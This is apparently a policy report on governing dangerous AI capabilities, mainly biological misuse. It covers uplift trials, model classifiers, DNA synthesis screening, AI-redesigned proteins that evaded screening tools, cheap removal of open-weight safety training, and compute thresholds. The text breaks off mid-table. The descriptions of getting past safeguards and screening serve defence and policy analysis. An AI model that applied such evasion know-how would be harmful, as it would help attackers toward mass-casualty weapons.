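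Governments can change some of these conditions too. A state that keeps part of its nuclear force on submarines can wait out a suspicious warning because it could still retaliate the next day. Kimball recommends abandoning plans for prompt retaliation and proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear use. A government could adopt either measure on its own, since waiting is safer than launching on a false alarm even if the other side has promised nothing.

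Defence against incoming missiles is the hardest case in the table, because approval takes too long and switching the system off may be fatal. Even a careful crew may shoot down the wrong aircraft, but the armed forces can limit where the automatic mode operates, for how long and against which kinds of target. For example, a ship's guns can be set to fire automatically at objects that fly like missiles and are seconds from impact, but to require an officer's approval for anything slower or further away.

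## Guarding against biological misuse outside the model

An outbreak can spread faster than people can develop and deploy defences against it. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast for a new disease. By then, about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts. A software company can send its customers a patch in minutes, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected.

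Biology is the hardest of the four capabilities to govern for other reasons too. Much of what a vaccine developer knows would also help someone trying to cause an outbreak. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops. Governments therefore have to estimate the risk from experiments in which nobody makes a weapon, rather than wait for attacks to show how large it is.

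### Tests, red teams and trials

The cheapest experiment is a knowledge test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61%, while human experts scored 21.6%. Such tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but they don't measure what a person could do with the model's help.

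In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how useful its answers would be. This is closer to the real threat, but it relies on a few people's opinions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that one of Anthropic's most important safety judgements may have involved fewer than ten experts.

The best evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign people by chance to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI, then compare how many succeed:

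*uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI*

An uplift of 1 means AI made no difference. The ratio can look impressive when success is rare. If one person in 1,000 succeeds without AI and two in 1,000 succeed with it, the uplift is 2, although 998 still fail.

The first trials found little benefit from AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which 100 participants did at most slightly better with GPT-4, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. Both used models that are now very old. The results since 2025 are more mixed. Two of the newer results in the table come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies.

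| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan in up to two days | Uplift of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, laboratory (2025) | 8 | Practical work | No evidence of uplift |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (2026) | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Answers 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
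| Active Site (2026) | 153 novices | Eight weeks of practical work | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without |

In the planning trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial from the six other developers it reviewed.

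A smaller trial from November 2026 shows how easily such results mislead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared plans novices wrote using the company's new model, Beam, with plans written using an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, though it acknowledged that the sample was small, that one result was a large outlier and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A trial that weak could easily have missed a real effect, so it can't establish that there was no material uplift.

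### Why high scores and modest laboratory results can both be true

The two 2026 trials in the table seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

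*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a study in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus for tasks that represented the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

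AI did help with parts of the work. About 69% of participants with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

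The results may differ because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as recognising healthy cells or keeping samples clean. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices also struggle to spot wrong answers, and the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials. An expert would have noticed some of these mistakes.

The people without AI also had eight weeks to look things up. Suppose 80% of them learn what to do, compared with 95% of those with AI, but only 7% of either group have the manual skill to do it. Then 5.6% succeed without AI and about 6.7% with it. AI has cut the share of people who don't know what to do from 20% to 5%, but a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to reliably detect the difference in success.

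The real trial was much too small for that. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% to finish with it. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it only weakly supports the claim that they made no difference.

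The study also made the task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, and did not have to carry out the steps as one continuous project. But the study may understate the danger from people with some university training in biology, who may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

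Evidence on newer models is inconclusive. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on some biology tests and worse on others, with no sudden jump. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but until results arrive, the best practical evidence is more than a year older than the models people use.

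### Adding safeguards before the evidence was clear

Developers could not wait for such trials. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections as a precaution, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with a basic science education to develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues drew on this case, among others, in finding that several companies added safeguards that year.

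The company's assessments have since become more worrying. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model had crossed the threshold of meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but not the threshold of replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held the second judgement "with some uncertainty", and MCNAIR's concern about the number of experts applies particularly to that judgement.

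Anthropic therefore released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain biology tasks, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. OpenAI likewise restricts access to GPT-Rosalind-6, its specialised biology model (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026).

Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that read conversations and stop those that look dangerous. Either safeguard can block requests that the other misses. In SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the normal safeguards had refused them throughout.

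Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap shows that an ordinary mistake can go unnoticed for months, though it is little evidence of how well the classifiers work.

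Even when a filter works, developers have to decide what it should block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that it is often hard to tell beneficial from harmful use, and cases the company has found illustrate this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases don't prove that any of the scientists was building a weapon, but they do suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group of users.

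### Screening DNA orders and customers

Safeguards inside one company's model don't limit what someone can learn from an open-weight model, a textbook or a trained biologist. Controls on the physical work apply wherever the knowledge came from. The most important control point is access to synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies or print on a benchtop machine.

A supplier that screens its orders compares each genetic sequence with a list of those linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and checks that the customer is a real organisation with a plausible reason for the purchase. If something looks wrong, a specialist investigates before the company ships anything. Most customers have legitimate reasons, so the supplier needs the customer check to tell a vaccine laboratory from a stranger placing the same order.

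Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA have voluntarily screened orders for years, which puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. In 2024, the US government made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding, but it largely relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the scheme. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

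The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main changes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years.

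As of December 2026, these duties are still being phased in, and they will apply in full only from October 2027. They do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with no federally funded customers can legally ignore the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market, and major US suppliers have supported such legislation. In June, GEN (2026) published an open letter that also called for mandatory screening.

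Rules elsewhere are weaker or less settled. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but they will take effect only if the Parliament and the Council adopt them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but small companies that sell only in their own countries would have no such incentive.

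In interviews reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), several biosecurity researchers welcomed the US policy but pointed out gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split purchases across suppliers so that none of them would see the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use and methods of altering DNA that don't start with an order for synthetic DNA.

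### When AI redesigns a protein

Screening software relies partly on a sequence's resemblance to known dangerous ones, so it may miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same thing. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to produce tens of thousands of altered designs for 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools, which did not reliably catch them.

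The researchers treated this like a software flaw and worked with the tools' developers on a fix before publishing. The upgraded tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), examined orders that divide a design into short pieces. Two of four repaired tools could reliably detect pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two, so the new US threshold is technically achievable. But a tool that looks for resemblance will always be weakest against designs that resemble nothing on its list, and Horvitz calls for other approaches to screening.

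One possible safeguard is to watermark proteins designed by AI. Google DeepMind has shown that it can do this without damaging the proteins' function, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could then recognise designs from a responsible company's tool. As with watermarked pictures, an attacker could use a tool that adds no mark, so watermarks would mostly help suppliers clear legitimate orders faster.

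In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting those goals would still leave up to one supplier in five without full screening, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

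### Laboratories, disease surveillance and vaccines

Laboratory oversight covers people who already have skills and equipment. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins must register with the government, secure their stocks and have staff pass a security check. Universities also have biosafety committees that review risky experiments. These controls also apply to people whom order screening would clear, such as a scientist with a legitimate job and bad intentions. They are weaker where research is private or a country does little to enforce its rules, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to compensate.

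If prevention fails, the most valuable thing is time. While an outbreak grows steadily, the number of cases multiplies over *t* days by:

*2^(t / d)*

Here *d* is the number of days that cases take to double. If they double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days. Acting two weeks earlier cuts the number of cases at any later date to a quarter, as long as growth continues. Testing waste water from cities and airports could give warning before hospitals notice anything unusual, although a laboratory has to know what to look for or sequence everything it finds.

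Since 2021, the G7 governments have supported a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be much faster than in 2020, but it isn't enough, because cases could multiply thousands of times before the first injection, and making billions of doses takes even longer. Good masks and clean indoor air matter in the meantime because they work against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones.

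The United States is not well prepared for biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some classes of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues use COVID-19 as a stress test of disease monitoring, and plan for detection, response and recovery as well as prevention. Gronvall similarly argues for spending more on vaccines and hospitals. These measures have a great advantage over controls on AI because they save lives in natural outbreaks even if no attacker ever uses a model.

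### How much rests on the physical work

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the Soviet, American and other programmes and found that hands-on knowledge spreads slowly, depends on teams and is easily lost, even when a state supplies the money. Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit this account. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues added that the research behind many warnings about AI was immature and often speculative.

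The laboratory trial supports the sceptics' view of novices. About 95% of participants were unable to finish, even with the best models of the day, a laboratory and eight weeks. Sceptics are also right that a high test score is poor evidence of a working weapon, and that alarm does harm, for example by leading to filters that turn away honest researchers.

Their argument is weaker for people who already have training. A model may be especially able to help someone who can do the physical work but lacks specialist advice, and the scientists in Anthropic's cases are closer to that description than to a beginner. The history also covers people who worked without today's AI. Even without AI, about one novice in 15 completed the trial's core tasks, which suggests that the barrier is high but not insurmountable when somebody else provides the laboratory.

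The physical work is still the best control point, and several developments could weaken it.

| Barrier | What protects it now | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining genetic material | Screening by many suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen, older benchtop machines, unfamiliar AI designs |
| Practical skill | Long training and experience | Better AI coaching and automated laboratories |
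| Access to a laboratory | Registration, security checks and colleagues who notice | Cheaper equipment and companies that do experiments without asking why |

Automation deserves the closest watch because it could replace the skill that novices lacked. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI's latest safety tests simulate laboratory work with harmless organisms to measure how much of it GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. A simulation leaves out spills, contamination and faulty equipment, so a good result would not mean that the model could run a real laboratory. Companies that rent out automated laboratories could prepare by screening customers and experiments much as DNA suppliers do.

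The barriers are also less independent than they appear in the table. With all its biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. One model might therefore help an attacker past several barriers, so governments can't estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each control will fail. If an open-weight model reaches that level, DNA suppliers will have to rely more on vetting customers and less on screening sequences.

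Serious risk remains even if every responsible developer and supplier takes care, mainly because one successful attack could kill so many people. The capability therefore counts as inherently risky for now, although nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an attack. Whatever that chance is, the most useful next step is a law that requires all suppliers to screen and funds NIST to test them. Such a law would slow down attackers whether they got their knowledge from a model or from a university course.

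## Limiting who can use a model and checking that the limit holds

Anthropic and OpenAI allow only vetted customers to use some of their most capable biology models. That restriction fails if someone steals the model, a customer lies to get an account, or another developer offers the same ability to everyone. Companies and governments can also limit access at other stages, starting with the chips developers use to train their models.

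### From chips to user accounts

A developer trains a frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, which the developer keeps on its own computers or a cloud company's. Customers send requests to the model over the internet.

| Control | What it can stop | Who must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | A rival state or foreign company gathering enough computing power to train a frontier model | Chip makers, allied governments and customs officers | Smuggling, renting chips in another country, and algorithms that need fewer chips |
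| Reporting of large training runs | Nothing directly, but officials can ask questions before the model is finished | Developers and cloud companies | Some developers may not report, and the size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model can do |
| Security of model weights | Theft of a restricted model | The developer, its staff and its suppliers | One stolen copy is enough |
| Identity checks on users | Anonymous use, and use by people the developer has banned | The developer and anyone who resells access | Stolen accounts, and honest users with nobody to vouch for them |
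| Refusal of harmful requests | Casual misuse | The developer | Harmful requests can look innocent, and innocent ones harmful |
| Account monitoring | Repeated misuse, including a task split into small steps | The developer, and sometimes the police | It often comes after the first harm and intrudes on privacy |

Export controls and reporting rules mainly affect states and large companies, because fraudsters don't train frontier models. The last three controls mainly affect customers, so they don't constrain a foreign government that trains its own model. Weight security matters in both cases, because anyone who steals the weights avoids every control on the finished service.

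A model's weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a drive smaller than a phone. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the network. They thought that developers could protect themselves against most criminals but that none could yet reliably keep out the most capable states.

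Some researchers want to build limits into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for very large training runs. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips, and each chip would stop working unless its owner renewed a licence. The paper compares this to income tax, which employers withhold before anyone can spend it and auditors check later. Licences would block unauthorised use in advance, and checks of data centres' records would look for any that got through.

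One of the proposal's co-authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, but governments that only want to enforce a limit could also use the plan. Its main problem is practical. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy. Even if chip makers added it tomorrow, chips already sold would keep working without a licence.

### When anyone can download the weights

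All the controls on the finished service depend on the developer running the model. If the developer publishes the weights and later discovers that the model gives dangerous advice, it can release a safer version, but people who want the advice will keep the old version. With a hosted model, the developer can correct the model for every customer at once.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people ask the model. Anthropic found the scientists whose research worried it because they were using its service. It would not have known about them if they had been running an open-weight model in their own laboratory.

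Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, but it does less to prevent a model from finding software flaws, because the model can do that with ordinary programming skill.

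Some control is still possible after a model's weights are published. The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, so many users rent a server from a cloud company, which could check who its customers are. Those checks would deter some people who need the largest models, but they wouldn't affect anyone using a smaller model on their own computer, and smaller models keep improving.

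Open weights also have benefits that an account with a developer can't fully replace. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and so does anyone who wants to repeat an experiment after the company has changed or withdrawn the hosted version. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A government that relies on an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will cut it off. For defenders, the main benefit is not depending on somebody else's filters, as Hugging Face's analysts found when investigating a break-in.

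These benefits don't require every model to be open. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines can use a model that knows very little virology. But some do require the most capable models to be open. Safety researchers who can examine only last year's models may miss problems that appear in this year's, and a company limited to weaker models will struggle to compete.

The harm a release adds also depends on what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that many studies of open-weight risks had not accounted for this. A release adds little harm if an equally capable model can already be downloaded, but a great deal if it is the first with a dangerous ability.

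### How much time a restriction buys

If open-weight developers will soon match a closed model, restricting the closed one only delays wider access. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, Luke Emberson of the same group put the average at about 3 months on an index that combines many tests. The most recent estimate, from the AI Security Institute, is 4 to 7 months, but it covers only cyber tasks and may be too low.

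Four to seven months is long enough for some defences and much too short for others. Anthropic plans to give software maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, so a well-staffed project could complete several rounds of repairs in that time. The EU's ban on nudification began to apply about nine months after the Council's first draft. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took about 11 months. The new American rules on DNA screening will apply in full about 29 months after the order that called for them.

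The actual delay from a restriction can be shorter or longer than the lag. If another company offers a similar hosted model with weaker checks after two months, the restriction delays anyone willing to switch by only two months. The delay can be longer because estimates of the lag usually start from a closed model's release, and a developer may give defenders private access before then.

Whether the gap will close depends partly on how one measures it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare developers who spend exponentially more on each generation of models with developers on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. One standard measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as computing power, *C*, rises, so the gap between the two developers is:

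*gap = A × C_small^(−α) − A × C_large^(−α)*

*A* and *α* are positive constants. *C* here counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so it grows for both developers. Both terms therefore shrink towards zero, and the gap eventually closes even though the difference in spending keeps widening. The gap also closes on any score with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100.

Other measures have no maximum. Suppose one model makes a mistake in one step out of 100 and another in one out of 1,000. Their scores on a test of single steps are nearly the same, at 99% and 99.9%. But on a 500-step job that any mistake would ruin, the first succeeds less than 1% of the time and the second about 61%. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to catch up in some areas and the biggest spenders to keep their lead in others.

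This suggests that restrictions will last longer for some capabilities than for others. Once a cheap model's advice is good enough to get a novice past a particular obstacle to a biological weapon, better advice adds little, so a restriction only provides time to strengthen the physical barriers. Breaking into a well-defended network depends more on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, so defenders with the best model may keep an advantage however good open models become. The argument is theoretical, though, and some open-weight developers are also increasing their spending, so the gap could close sooner than a comparison with fixed budgets implies.

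### Why a fixed computing threshold goes out of date

Laws often use computing power to decide which models need extra care, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The usual measure is the total number of operations in the training run. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and California's main law on frontier models applies above 10^26.

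The trouble is that better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, then after *t* years it takes:

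*10^26 / 3^t*

| Years from now | Operations needed | California's threshold (10^26) | The EU's threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | On the line | Above |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Below | Barely above |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

California's threshold stops covering models with this ability almost immediately, and the EU's stops after about 25 months. More companies can afford the smaller training runs, so the ability spreads just as the thresholds stop covering it.

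Training also accounts for only part of the computing power behind a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model do more calculations before it answers. A user who pays for more of these calculations may get better results from a model whose training run stayed below the threshold.

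Regulators can revise a threshold, and the European Commission can change the EU's without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing power. But a threshold divided by three every year would soon cover many ordinary models, most of them harmless.

Computing-power thresholds cause confusion partly because they can have two purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, should rise as training runs get bigger. One number can't also catch every model with a known dangerous ability, because that threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Computing power works better for deciding who has to test a model than for deciding whether the model is dangerous. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, but they at least measure the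 ability itself.

### Checking another country's training runs

A government can demand records from its own companies. Checking whether a rival state keeps to an agreed limit is harder, and the rival will want to know what else the checks might reveal.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors sometimes had to visit, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

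Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, then imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to announce in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would limit surprise but leave both sides free to build whatever they liked, so it would restrict them less than a cap on capabilities would.

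Much of the necessary evidence is observable. A data centre with thousands of advanced chips is a large building that uses a lot of electricity and needs cooling and fast connections. The parties could compare its records with chip sales, and future chips might produce cryptographic proof of how much work they had done without revealing what the work was. But the building may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors confirming the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratory trains models. Vaynman and Volpe identified this problem for widely used technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart.

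Sensors and satellites can replace some inspectors, but Daley's main argument is that better technology can make agreement harder. Software that spots a hidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking records. Somebody might work out a laboratory's research schedule by combining a list of when its chips were busy with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The country handing over the records also has to consider what a rival could learn from them years later with better AI.

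A cautious government will therefore share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks mean more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

The later history of nuclear testing gives this argument mixed support. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing shared methods of detecting tests, and a treaty banning all tests, including underground ones, opened for signature in 1996. So better monitoring can help countries reach an agreement. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect every small test, and the treaty has never entered into force.

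Daley proposes to slow the cycle down with monitoring equipment that separates the answer to the agreed question from all other information and lets the inspected country verify what inspectors collected and kept. Experts from both sides should test the equipment together before negotiators commit to a position. Daley admits it is conjecture that such equipment can keep secrets from a determined state.

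Checks also have to be fast. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations a second would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Inspectors who arrive two months later may find that the developer has already copied the model to other sites, and a finished model leaves nothing they can count and seal as they could a tonne of uranium.

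Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, which may not hold for a country that thinks it is winning. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A few days later President Trump played down cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Such a channel is still worth having because it can help explain an accident without inspections, but neither country can use it to find out what the other is training.

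### Which rules bind developers in December 2026

Developers have made many public commitments about safety, but only some have legal force.

| Source | Main duties | Legal status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model. For the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks | Binding, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
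| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results | Voluntary | None announced |

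The EU's rules are the strictest of these. They cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the basic duties as keeping documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of manipulation, loss of human control, and harm to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

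The Commission has strong powers to enforce these rules but less capacity to use them. It can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That is quick for a new regulator, but requesting documents is much easier than testing a frontier model.

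The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed how much regulators still depend on what companies choose to disclose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for public complaints.

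California's law makes some of developers' promises legally binding. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Because they write the framework themselves, they have an incentive to word it vaguely. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

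No comparable federal law exists. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is meant to fill this gap. Trump signed it with senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. He called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

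In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

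Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, and a company that misses one will have to explain itself to the officials who negotiated it. But deadlines give those officials no power to fine the company or stop a release. The auditor's position is also weak. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow standards set by others and face inspections by a regulator. An AI auditor has no agreed safety standard to apply, and a company that dislikes the findings could hire a different auditor the next year.

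Outside testing before release has the same weakness. The AI Security Institute and SecureBio learned a great deal about GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let them test it with safeguards switched off. A company that fears a bad result can offer less access or less time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but it allows exceptions, for example if a company can't find a qualified one. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. These experts wouldn't need the company's goodwill, but they would need enough time and computing power to test the model properly.

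## Choosing between open use, restriction and prohibition

Some people will get around any limit on access, so anyone deciding how to treat a capability has to consider what happens when a limit fails as well as what it prevents. Governments have five broad options, listed here from mildest to most severe. Developers can apply most of them to their own models.

| Option | What it means | What must be true for it to be right |
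|---|---|---|
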